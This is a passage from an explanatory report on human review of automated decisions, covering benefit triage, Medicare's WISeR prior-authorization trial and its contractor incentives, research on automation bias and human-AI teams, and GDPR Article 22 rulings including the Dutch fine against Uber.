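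*To Defer or Not to Defer?* also accounts for the longer waits other people face when a case goes to a busy reviewer instead of an idle one. The system learns during use from human feedback, which arrives late and covers only the cases it chose to send. If an agency's system learns this way and wrongly treats one kind of case as safe, it stops sending those cases to reviewers and never gets the evidence that would correct it. Sending reviewers some randomly chosen files helps with this problem too.

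Value-laden decisions raise a more basic difficulty, because developers need to know the right answer to identify mistakes. They could ask a panel, but its members might disagree about the man who missed three interviews. Treating the reviewers' past decisions as the right answers would be worse, because the reviewers would then appear never to make mistakes, and the system would learn to copy their habits, including any prejudices.

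### When the important fact is missing

Software can fail to distinguish a morally unusual case from a routine one. For example, 1,000 claimants might have files that contain the same two facts, a missed interview and a missed deadline. Twenty of them were in hospital and still qualify, while the other 980 no longer do. A well-trained model will estimate a 2% chance that stopping any one person's payments is a mistake. That estimate is right on average, but it is so low that the system will probably flag no one for review, including the twenty who still qualify.

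A more accurate model can't solve this using the same data, because people with identical files get identical scores. Selecting cases by stakes also fails if nobody recorded that the person was ill. Each of the twenty would have about a 1 in 190 chance of being in the invented agency's random sample.

Changing what the agency records would help more. The renewal form could ask why someone missed an interview, and staff who answer the phone could be allowed to send any file to a reviewer. The agency could also check other records. Medicaid was presumably paying some of Young's hospital bills, so the state may already have had evidence that she was seriously ill. A language model could search letters and call notes for facts the form doesn't ask about, but it would miss phone calls that nobody wrote down.

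Even then, someone has to decide which facts justify a second look. A designer might think of the nun who was playing the organ and still decide that her reason doesn't justify one. That is a moral judgment about whose circumstances deserve attention, and the designer makes it before any reviewer opens a file.

The agency also makes a value judgment when it decides which mistakes to look for when it flags cases. Suppose it can flag 55,000 cases by either of two methods. The first finds 12,000 mistakes, of which 2,000 are wrongful stops and the rest wrongful payments. The second finds only 9,000 mistakes, but 5,000 of them are wrongful stops. The first is better if all mistakes count equally. The second is much better if a wrongful stop is nine times as bad as a wrongful payment, because it scores 49,000 (5,000 × 9 + 4,000) and the first scores 28,000 (2,000 × 9 + 10,000). A technical team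 that maximizes the number of mistakes found has chosen the first method without anyone discussing how much each kind of mistake matters.

### Routing requests for medical treatment

Human review doesn't always help the person whose case is reviewed. It helps a claimant if the software would have refused her request, but it puts her at risk of refusal if the software would have approved it. This explains much of the argument about prior authorization, in which a doctor asks an insurer to approve a treatment before the patient has it.

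Insurers' software approves the requests for care that look straightforward and sends the others to a clinician. UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters in July that AI doesn't determine whether the company approves or denies care, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. Cigna and Aetna have made similar statements. Stacie Sutter, whose company handles billing for hospitals and doctors and so has an interest in the dispute, told TechTarget that insurers are technically right that AI doesn't deny care, but that it "determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway".

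Suppose software approves some requests automatically and sends the rest to clinicians, who refuse a quarter of them. A patient whose request goes to a clinician then has a 25% risk of refusal, while a patient whose request is approved automatically has none. That difference is reasonable if the request sent to the clinician is more doubtful, but not if both patients have the same condition and the software simply couldn't read a scan in one of the files.

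An insurer could find out by adding some automatically approved requests, unmarked, to the clinicians' work. If the clinicians refused many of these too, the patients who got automatic approval would have got it partly because the software didn't send their requests to a clinician. Sutter wants insurers to publish approval, denial and overturn rates separately for requests that went to a clinician and requests that didn't. She also wants them to say what the software looks for, because doctors who don't know may spend hours adding details that make no difference.

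Sending clinicians only the possible refusals is still sensible in many ways. If they had to read every easy request too, most patients would gain nothing and everyone would wait longer.

### Medicare's WISeR programme

The traditional form of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year trial of prior authorization in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial covers more than a dozen services that CMS thinks are open to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. About 207,500 people in those states received at least one of these services in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's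 New WISeR Model* (2026).

A private technology company handles the requests in each state. CMS set out the original design in *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), and it combines several ways of selecting cases:

- CMS left out emergency care and tried to exclude services where a delay could endanger the patient.
- Software may approve a request alone, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal.
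- Doctors can become exempt if the contractor has approved at least 90% of their requests, although CMS can withdraw the exemption.
- After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician.
- CMS audits the contractors' decisions.

Doctors can also skip prior authorization, but the contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

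One contractor, Humata Health, described its process in *A 2026 Roadmap for Collaborative AI*. If its software finds that a request meets Medicare's criteria, the requesting doctor gets an approval in four or five minutes on average, and no person reviews it. Otherwise a nurse reads the file and an AI-written summary that highlights the unmet criteria. The nurse can approve the request or pass it to a reviewing doctor, who makes the final decision. Humata reports a figure of 88% for "AI affirmed cases that should've affirmed". This seems to mean that the software approved 88% of the requests that deserved approval and sent the other 12% to a person. The figure doesn't show how many of those 12% were then refused, which matters most to the patients.

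#### How the contractors earn money

The contractors that normally handle Medicare claims receive payment for the cost of their reviews, as GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026) explains. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits the federal government for Congress.) WISeR contractors instead get a share of the money that Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. Under the 2025 design, CMS works out the payment for a refusal in four steps:

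1. It takes the average amount that Medicare paid for that service in the region over the previous 12 months.
2. It subtracts a percentage for claims that Medicare's usual contractors would have refused anyway.
3. It multiplies the result by the contractor's share.
4. It adjusts the payment for quality, including the accuracy and speed of decisions.

The contractor loses the payment if the doctor resubmits the request successfully or wins an appeal. CMS amended the payment method in December 2025, according to the *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), so some details may have changed. The CMS factsheet for doctors also describes the pay as a share of averted spending.

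The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the programme, puts the contractors' share at up to 20%. The advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered puts it at up to 25% and reports, in *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used to Deny Medicare Patients Care*, that CMS's own actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

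Suppose the contractor's share is 20%, Medicare's usual contractors would have refused 3% of claims, and the service costs $1,000. The contractor earns $194 for a refusal that lasts ($1,000 × 0.97 × 0.2) and nothing for an approval. A low quality score cuts payments by only 5% to 10%, according to documents that EFF obtained and Cohen (2026) describes in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*. The contractor would therefore still earn at least about $175 for the refusal.

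This could affect which requests the software approves by itself. If a clinician's review costs the contractor $100 and a lasting refusal of a $1,000 service earns it $194, review pays only when the chance of a lasting refusal is above 52% ($100 ÷ $194). Stimulator services cost Medicare an average of $17,200 in 2024, according to KFF, so a lasting refusal would earn the contractor about $3,340, and a 3% chance would be enough. A contractor could therefore make money by sending clinicians expensive requests that they nearly always approve.

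No public evidence shows that any contractor set its software this way. Medicare has good reason to review expensive services more closely, and CMS can punish a contractor for bad decisions or remove it from the programme. But the contractor's calculation doesn't include the pain of a patient who waits for a clinician to approve a request that software could have approved in minutes.

#### What happened in the first year

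The contractors' approval rates have differed a lot. Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, reported in August, in slides for the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026), that it was approving about 80% of cases. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that officials in Texas estimated that 62% of requests succeeded on the first try. EFF found that Washington's contractor, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. These figures cover different periods and probably different mixes of treatments, so they don't prove that the contractors apply different standards. However, CMS told Virtix in March that its pattern of denials raised questions.

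Some patients' chances of approval may have depended on whether the software was ready. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its system wasn't ready and that the company would automatically approve every request until it was. In its August slides, Innovaccer acknowledged that real cases "surface edge cases that planning could not anticipate".

The rule that a clinician must review every refusal also didn't help people who got no answer. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) quotes a February letter from CMS telling Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the limit was three. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. EFF found another request that had waited 83 days. A wait like that may be as bad as a refusal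 for a patient in pain, but it doesn't trigger a review.

In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a proposal to repeal the programme. CMS still plans to expand it, and a 2025 planning document lists cancer treatment and MRI scans among the possible additions. That would weaken the original protection for patients who can't safely wait.

TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* describes a research letter in the medical journal JAMA, which found that use of the targeted services fell by about 20% in the six states compared with other states. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the lost care was wasteful. Some of the fall may come from refusals, and some may come from doctors who stopped offering these treatments because they expected a refusal or didn't have time for the paperwork. If some doctors did stop, no method of selecting cases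 for review can include their patients, because nobody submitted a request for them.

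## Making sure reviewers correct the machine

The invented agency's triage sends about 12,100 wrong decisions to its reviewers. Reviewers can still miss these mistakes, or change decisions that were sound. Most rules about automated decisions are based on the assumption that people will rarely do either.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and the remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that most of the research suggests people can't.

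He thinks all three approaches fail. An agency can get around a restriction on fully automated decisions by having somebody sign them. Officials with discretion tend to override the machine in the wrong cases. And none of the seven documents defines meaningful involvement, so agencies have to guess what the law requires.

### False assurance

Green's bigger worry is that a promise of human oversight makes people accept systems they would otherwise reject. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges sentence defendants with the help of COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court doubted the program's accuracy and fairness, so it relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence,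 and if it does change some, the court's doubts still matter.

Oversight can also shift blame from the people who supply and adopt a system to the people who use it. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Such a tool might still supply leads, but only if detectives reject 24 of every 25 matches. The chief and the companies had chosen to put detectives in that position.

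Green would make agencies justify a system before they adopt it, in two stages:

1. The agency writes a report explaining why an algorithm belongs in this decision at all. If people are going to oversee it, the agency must test whether they can, starting with members of the public in a laboratory and going on to the staff who would do the work.
2. The public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency can't use the system without approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments may use only if the city council agrees.

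The report would have to cover how much discretion the decision needs and how far the algorithm can be trusted. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has done well in rigorous tests, software can do most of the work. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is poor, people should decide alone. In cases between these two, Green wants people to decide without the algorithm unless tests show that it improves their decisions.

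This puts the burden of proof in a sensible place. Indiana would have struggled to write such a report about its missed-interview rule. But the default of people deciding alone is less safe than it sounds, because they also make mistakes, and the invented agency's reviewers would have 2.7 minutes for each renewal. An agency should have to test that arrangement too. A council may be no better than a court at judging technical evidence, though it can refuse to approve a system that comes with none.

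Green also argues that an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs a lot of overriding. That seems too strong when the algorithm is used for triage. The invented agency's software is right about 97% of renewals overall but wrong in 22% of the files it flags, so a good reviewer would often override it on those files, which would suggest that the flagging works.

### Why people miss the machine's mistakes

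Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It causes omission errors, where someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and commission errors, where someone follows the machine's advice despite evidence against it. A reviewer makes a commission error, for example, by approving a cut-off for "failure to cooperate" when the file contains a note of the claimant's phone call. Experts make these mistakes too. Police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

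Correcting the machine is difficult partly because checking a decision can be harder than making one. An agency usually buys software because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to spot its bad predictions. Green takes this point from Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it one of the "ironies of automation".

Anchoring makes it worse, because people hold on to the first piece of information they get. A reviewer who reads "possible fraud" at the top of the screen will probably read the rest of the file with fraud in mind. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and members of the public also gave more weight to risk, compared with other considerations, when they saw a risk score, and did so without noticing. This is a particular problem for decisions that depend on value judgments, because a reviewer may believe she is deciding for herself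 how to weigh a claimant's hardship against the cost to the public when the software has already influenced her.

Tiredness and routine have a similar effect. Someone who has agreed with the last forty recommendations has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. People also get worse at work they no longer do. A new reviewer at the invented agency would mostly see files the software had flagged, and might never learn what an ordinary renewal looks like.

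Some reviewers see a mistake and let it pass. When Poland's employment offices introduced a program that sorted unemployed people into categories, the handbook for staff said that the system would record every change they made. A trainer warned them not to correct the results "because the Ministry will check it", and they rarely made corrections.

People can also trust a machine too little and reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. American judges often depart from risk scores, usually to detain people whose scores favour release. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical is therefore not enough, because they need to be sceptical in the cases where the machine is likely to be wrong.

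### How reviewers do in studies

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did alone and how well they did together. The tasks included spotting fake reviews and classifying images, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

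People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 on a scale where 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. That gap was 0.27 in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, which is what a benefits reviewer mostly does.

The average hides a large difference, which depends on who was better to begin with. One set of experiments used the same design, and AI of the same accuracy, for different tasks:

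| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were good at identifying birds apparently knew when to ignore the AI, but people who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews didn't, and they made its results worse. The same pattern held across all the experiments. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (an effect size of 0.46), and when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse (an effect size of 0.54).

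This supports sending reviewers the cases they would decide better than the software, which is the aim of learning to defer. But there is little direct evidence for dividing the work in advance. Only three of the experiments tried it, and their average gain of 0.22 could have been due to chance.

These results may also underestimate benefits reviewers. In many laboratory tasks the person and the machine look at the same picture or text, whereas a reviewer can phone a hospital for information the machine lacks. Participants also had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that reported the experiments. A typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told them whether they had been right. Only ten of the papers included any conditions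 with that kind of feedback.

People and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone when people got feedback (0.12) and slightly worse when they didn't (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its output. The combination lost 0.31 if people got explanations but no feedback and gained 0.30 if they got both, though few results included both and the gain might not be real. None of the studies had assigned feedback at random, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference. The pattern still makes sense, because an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and people can't learn which explanations to distrust if nobody tells them how the case turned out.

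#### Judges who overrode a risk score

Real officials have more experience and more at stake than people in a laboratory. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large American city. The judges saw a score for each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and a recommendation to release or detain, which they could overrule. The data run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

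A judge's overrides are hard to evaluate for two reasons. First, a lenient judge releases more people, so more of them will miss court, but that may reflect her values rather than poor prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. Second, nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Because defendants were assigned to judges more or less by chance, different judges saw similar people. They could therefore use the results of more lenient judges to help estimate how defendants detained by others would have behaved.

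On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by tossing a coin. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The better judges seem to have made good use of facts the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on a defendant's mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic events, becoming more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. The weaker judges were more likely to have worked in law enforcement, but the two groups otherwise had similar backgrounds, so an agency could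 not easily have picked out the better judges from their CVs.

This weakens the case for relying on discretion alone, but bail is an unusual decision. By law, these judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, so we can measure who predicted it better. Such a comparison could not show whether an official had given the right weight to a claimant's illness.

#### Results that favour reviewers

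Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County have done better. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues evaluated the county's screening model in 2020 and, as Green acknowledges, found that staff overrode many of its errors. Screeners also know what the caller has told them, which may explain how they could tell that a score was wrong.

There is some support for this in medicine. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which AI predictions improved the accuracy of radiologists' decisions on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient. They also cite research showing that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they know when the guidelines don't fit. But most departures from the guidelines for one common heart condition had no measurable justification. Reviewers seem to need extra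 knowledge for their overrides to be worthwhile, but they may not use it well.

#### Older tools and language models

Nearly all of this evidence concerns older tools, which gave people a score, a label or a short explanation. The bail data end in early 2020 and the pooled experiments in mid-2023. A language model can write a full page of reasons and answer a reviewer's questions about the file. That may help her find the letter that matters, or it may make a bad decision look well considered. The results on explanations without feedback are a reason to worry about bad decisions looking better than they are, but they can't settle which effect to expect.

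As software improves, it can also come to outperform the people who review its decisions. The pooled experiments suggest that a reviewer who sees only what the machine sees will help when the machine performs worse than the reviewer, and do harm when it performs better. If that still holds, agencies will have to rely less on reviewers' skill at reading a file and more on their ability to find information that isn't in it.

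### What review achieves at the invented agency

Suppose the invented agency's reviewers fix half the wrong decisions they see and wrongly change 2% of the correct ones. They see about 12,095 wrong decisions and 47,905 correct ones, so they fix about 6,050 mistakes and make about 960 new ones. The total number of mistakes falls from 30,000 to about 24,900.

| Wrong decisions that reviewers fix | Sound decisions that they wrongly change | Mistakes fixed | New mistakes | Total afterwards |
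|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 6,050 | 960 | 24,900 |
| 80% | 2% | 9,680 | 960 | 21,300 |
| 30% | 2% | 3,630 | 960 | 27,300 |
| 50% | 10% | 6,050 | 4,790 | 28,700 |
| 20% | 10% | 2,420 | 4,790 | 32,400 |
| 100% | 0% | 12,095 | 0 | 17,900 |

Reviewers in the fifth row do more harm than good, as most of the bail judges did. Even the perfect reviewers in the last row do not correct the 17,900 mistakes in files that nobody opens.

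Whether review helps depends on how common mistakes are. Let *s* be the share of files that contain a mistake, *c* the share of mistakes that reviewers fix, and *f* the share of correct decisions that they make wrong. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if *c* × *s* is greater than *f* × (1 − *s*), which means *s* must be greater than *f* / (*c* + *f*). If reviewers fix 50% of mistakes and make 2% of correct decisions wrong, review reduces the number of mistakes only when more than 3.8% of files contain one.

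The flagged files are far above this line, at 21.8%, but the 5,000 random files are below it, at 1.9%. In the random files, reviewers fix about 48 mistakes and make about 98. The agency still needs these files to learn what the flagging misses, but it shouldn't let a reviewer change a decision in them without a second reviewer's agreement. If the second reviewer judges independently at the same rates, the two of them fix about 24 mistakes and make about 2. Only the 146 or so files that the first reviewer wants to change need a second look, which takes about 110 hours.

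The same calculation counts against hiring 470 more reviewers so that every renewal gets 45 minutes. At these rates, the reviewers would fix 15,000 mistakes and make 19,400 new ones, leaving 34,400, which is more than the software makes without them. Nearly all the software's decisions are sound, so wrongly changing even a small share of them adds many mistakes. But some mistakes do more harm than others. Reviewing everything could still be worthwhile if most of the new mistakes were payments to people who no longer qualify, and most of the ones fixed were payments wrongly stopped.

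### Turning the evidence into working rules

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has published some of the most practical advice on getting reviewers to correct the machine. The March 2025 consultation draft of its *Meaningful Human Intervention* groups the suggestions under people, technology and design, process, and governance, and the final version followed in July. The authority doesn't treat the suggestions as a checklist, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

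#### People

Reviewers should be able to consider facts that the algorithm ignores, and to contact the person when something looks odd. The authority imagines an algorithm that marks a warehouse worker as a poor performer for clocking in late, when the reviewer can see that she was at the dentist. The evidence for this recommendation is fairly good, since the better bail judges seem to have gained their advantage from facts the algorithm ignored. The invented agency would need to give reviewers the call notes, the letters and a telephone.

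The authority also wants reviewers to understand roughly how the algorithm works and to receive training on automation bias. Green reports that this bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine, so an agency shouldn't count training as a safeguard, though it is still worth having.

#### Technology and design

The simplest defence against anchoring is to have reviewers reach their own view before they see the software's proposal. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this cognitive forcing and suggests it as an occasional test of whether there is enough room for human judgment. An agency could make it routine by hiding the proposal until the reviewer has written down a provisional decision and a reason. Some experiments found that cognitive forcing improved decisions, and Green, who is sceptical about most safeguards, calls it promising.

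It also takes time. If it added five minutes to each case, the invented agency could review 54,000 files instead of 60,000. If the 6,000 dropped files were average flagged files, reviewers would have to fix about 55% of the mistakes in the files they review, up from 50%, to correct as many as before. That seems achievable, but the agency would have to measure it.

The design of the screen also matters, because a red risk score suggests guilt before the reviewer has read the file. The authority therefore recommends a more neutral display. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was flying towards them, and the authority blames a display that didn't clearly show the plane's direction. The authority also recommends explaining the score on the screen, but this is harder to support because Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations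 made no significant difference. Explanations may even do harm if reviewers never learn which ones were wrong.

To keep reviews from becoming routine, the authority suggests giving reviewers some cases without algorithmic output and mixing in people whom the algorithm didn't select. The invented agency's random files would serve this purpose as long as nothing on the screen marks them as random. The cases without output would also help reviewers keep their skills.

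#### Process

The authority doesn't set a minimum time per case, because the time needed depends on the decision, but it warns against daily quotas and targets. The best evidence for protecting time is the research on patent examiners, who did worse work when they had fewer hours. That research doesn't show that 45 minutes is right for a benefits renewal. An agency could test this by giving three groups of reviewers comparable files, with 20, 45 or 90 minutes per file, and counting the mistakes each group catches.

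Reviewers also need the authority to change the machine's result easily, without having to explain themselves to a suspicious manager. The Polish employment offices show what happens when they lack it. But authority does little by itself. The American bail judges had plenty of it, and most of them used it badly. Reviewers also need better information and some way of learning from their mistakes.

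Some agencies make staff write a justification, or get a supervisor's approval, before they override the software. Green thinks researchers should test these rules. They could go wrong, because a tired reviewer will agree with the software if agreeing takes one click while disagreeing takes a form and a meeting. It would be fairer to ask for a short reason whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees.

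#### Governance

Whoever runs the agency should remain responsible for the system, rather than leaving that to the person reviewing a file. The authority recommends involving reviewers in the design, since they know which facts the form leaves out, and testing the whole process with them before it goes into use. This is close to the tests that Green wants, but without the vote at the end. One worry is that few agencies would run a demanding test voluntarily, and the case of the Dutch tax office gives some grounds for it.

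In August 2025 the authority wrote to that office, which uses more than 100 tools, the oldest from the mid-1990s, to choose tax returns and other cases for extra attention. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), the explanatory note to the letter, records that, by the office's own account, people were involved with more than three-quarters of the tools and nobody was involved with almost 15%. For a few tools, the office didn't know whether anyone was involved. It had tested only a very small number for bias. The authority told the office to find out whether the human involvement was meaningful and to send a plan by 1 December.

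### Measuring whether review works

Many organizations track the override rate, which is the share of cases where the reviewer changes the machine's decision. It is easy to collect, and a rate near zero may mean reviewers are approving everything. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends it only as a starting point for further investigation, and the example of the invented agency shows why.

The agency's reviewers change about 7,000 of the 60,000 decisions they see, or 11.7%, and about 86% of those changes are right. A second team that also changed 7,000 decisions but picked them at random would fix about 1,400 mistakes and create 5,600, leaving the agency with 34,200 mistakes instead of 24,900. Both teams would have the same override rate. Similarly, the good and bad bail judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper.

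A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret. The rate may fall because reviewers are getting careless, or because the software has improved and there is less to correct. A manager who sets a target for overrides will get them, but not necessarily in the cases that need correcting.

An agency learns much more from test cases with known answers. Somebody deliberately gives reviewers misleading data or a wrong output to see whether they notice, which the authority compares to mystery shopping. The test set should also include sound decisions, or a reviewer could get full marks by rejecting everything. The files should be invented, or copies of closed ones, so that no claimant waits for a payment while the agency tests its staff.

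The invented agency could give each of its 30 reviewers 20 files with a planted mistake and 20 sound ones every year. At 45 minutes per file, that takes 900 hours, or 2% of its review time. If the reviewers caught 300 of the 600 planted mistakes, the office's true catch rate would probably be between 46% and 54%. But a single reviewer who caught 10 of 20 might have a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%, so one year's results are too few for ranking staff.

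Telling reviewers the correct answers after they decide test cases gives them the feedback that most experiments left out. The evidence that feedback helps is tentative, but test cases are one of the few ways to provide it quickly. Real cases often provide it late or not at all, since an appeal may take months and many people who lose their benefits never appeal. The agency should use the test results mainly to improve the work, because close monitoring can make reviewers afraid to disagree with the software, as it did in Poland.

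Planted mistakes don't help when the right answer is in dispute, as it is for the man who missed three interviews. In such cases, the agency can plant a fact instead. It could put a hospital letter among the papers in a test file, then check whether the reviewer mentions it and says how much it counted. Two reviewers might still reach different decisions, but the agency would at least know that both had read the letter.

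## Meeting the legal duty to involve a person

An agency may have to keep its human reviewers even if they create more mistakes than they fix, because the law requires a person to take part. The best-known such requirement is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018.

### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Ending somebody's medical cover clearly meets this test, while choosing which advert they see usually doesn't. The same test applies whether the software uses machine learning or just checks a deadline.

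An organization can still let software decide alone in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorizes it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

An organization that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorizes the decision instead, that law must supply the safeguards, which Article 22 doesn't list. A parliament could therefore allow a benefits agency to stop payments automatically and offer claimants something other than review by an official. Tighter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

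Safeguards that people have to ask for don't help those who don't know about them. Dutch research from April 2026 found that nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency might try to escape it by having somebody click "approve". Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 rule this out. They require the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. The Dutch guidance on reviewers develops the same idea.

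### When a score counts as a decision

Splitting the work between two companies offered another way to avoid the duty. Schufa, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts, and banks use the scores when deciding on loans. One applicant whom a lender had turned down asked Schufa how it had calculated the score. Schufa explained its method in broad terms but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

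The Court of Justice of the EU rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, applicants couldn't get an explanation of the score, because the bank would be unable to give one and the credit agency wouldn't have to. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they don't invoke it.

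The judgment makes it risky to rely on a signature at the end of an automated process. Whether the signature is enough depends on how much the signer relies on the software, but the court didn't say how much is too much. The invented agency's override rate couldn't establish whether its reviewers relied on the software too much. The agency would have a better defence if it could show what they had read and whom they had phoned.

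It is also unclear when choosing someone for a closer look counts as a decision. The Dutch government had to consider this for the software that selects tax returns and allowance applications. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) responds to a request to clarify the scope of Article 22 so that ministers could tell whether they needed new legislation. A selection that adds a quick check may do little harm, but one that freezes payments for months could easily count as significant.

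### What the person must be told

In February 2025 the same court considered explanations of automated decisions in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check suggested that she might not pay, and she wanted to know why.

The court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither the formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against her right to know.

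This would tell people much more than Indiana's three-digit reason codes did. But an explanation can meet the standard and still leave out what matters to the claimant. An agency could have truthfully told Omega Young that she would have kept her Medicaid if she had attended the interview, which she already knew. She needed to know whether anybody had considered why she couldn't attend, and the judgment doesn't require anybody to consider that.

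### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software suspend and dismiss drivers. It is the second-largest GDPR fine, after the €1.2 billion Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organization. The Ligue complained to the French regulator, which passed the matter to the Netherlands because Uber's European headquarters are there. The events took place between 2018 and 2022.

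Uber's systems looked for signs of fraud, such as unnecessary detours that raised the fare, or drivers accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. Uber temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and, the Dutch data protection authority found, permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The authority's summary in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes all these suspensions and deactivations as fully automated decisions.

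*Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Drivers couldn't earn anything through Uber while their accounts were blocked, so the decisions affected them significantly. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, made the main point in its statement: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

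Uber strongly disagrees. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and weren't made permanent without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. This last claim contradicts the authority's finding about drivers with low ratings, so the courts will probably have to examine how Uber handled those cases.

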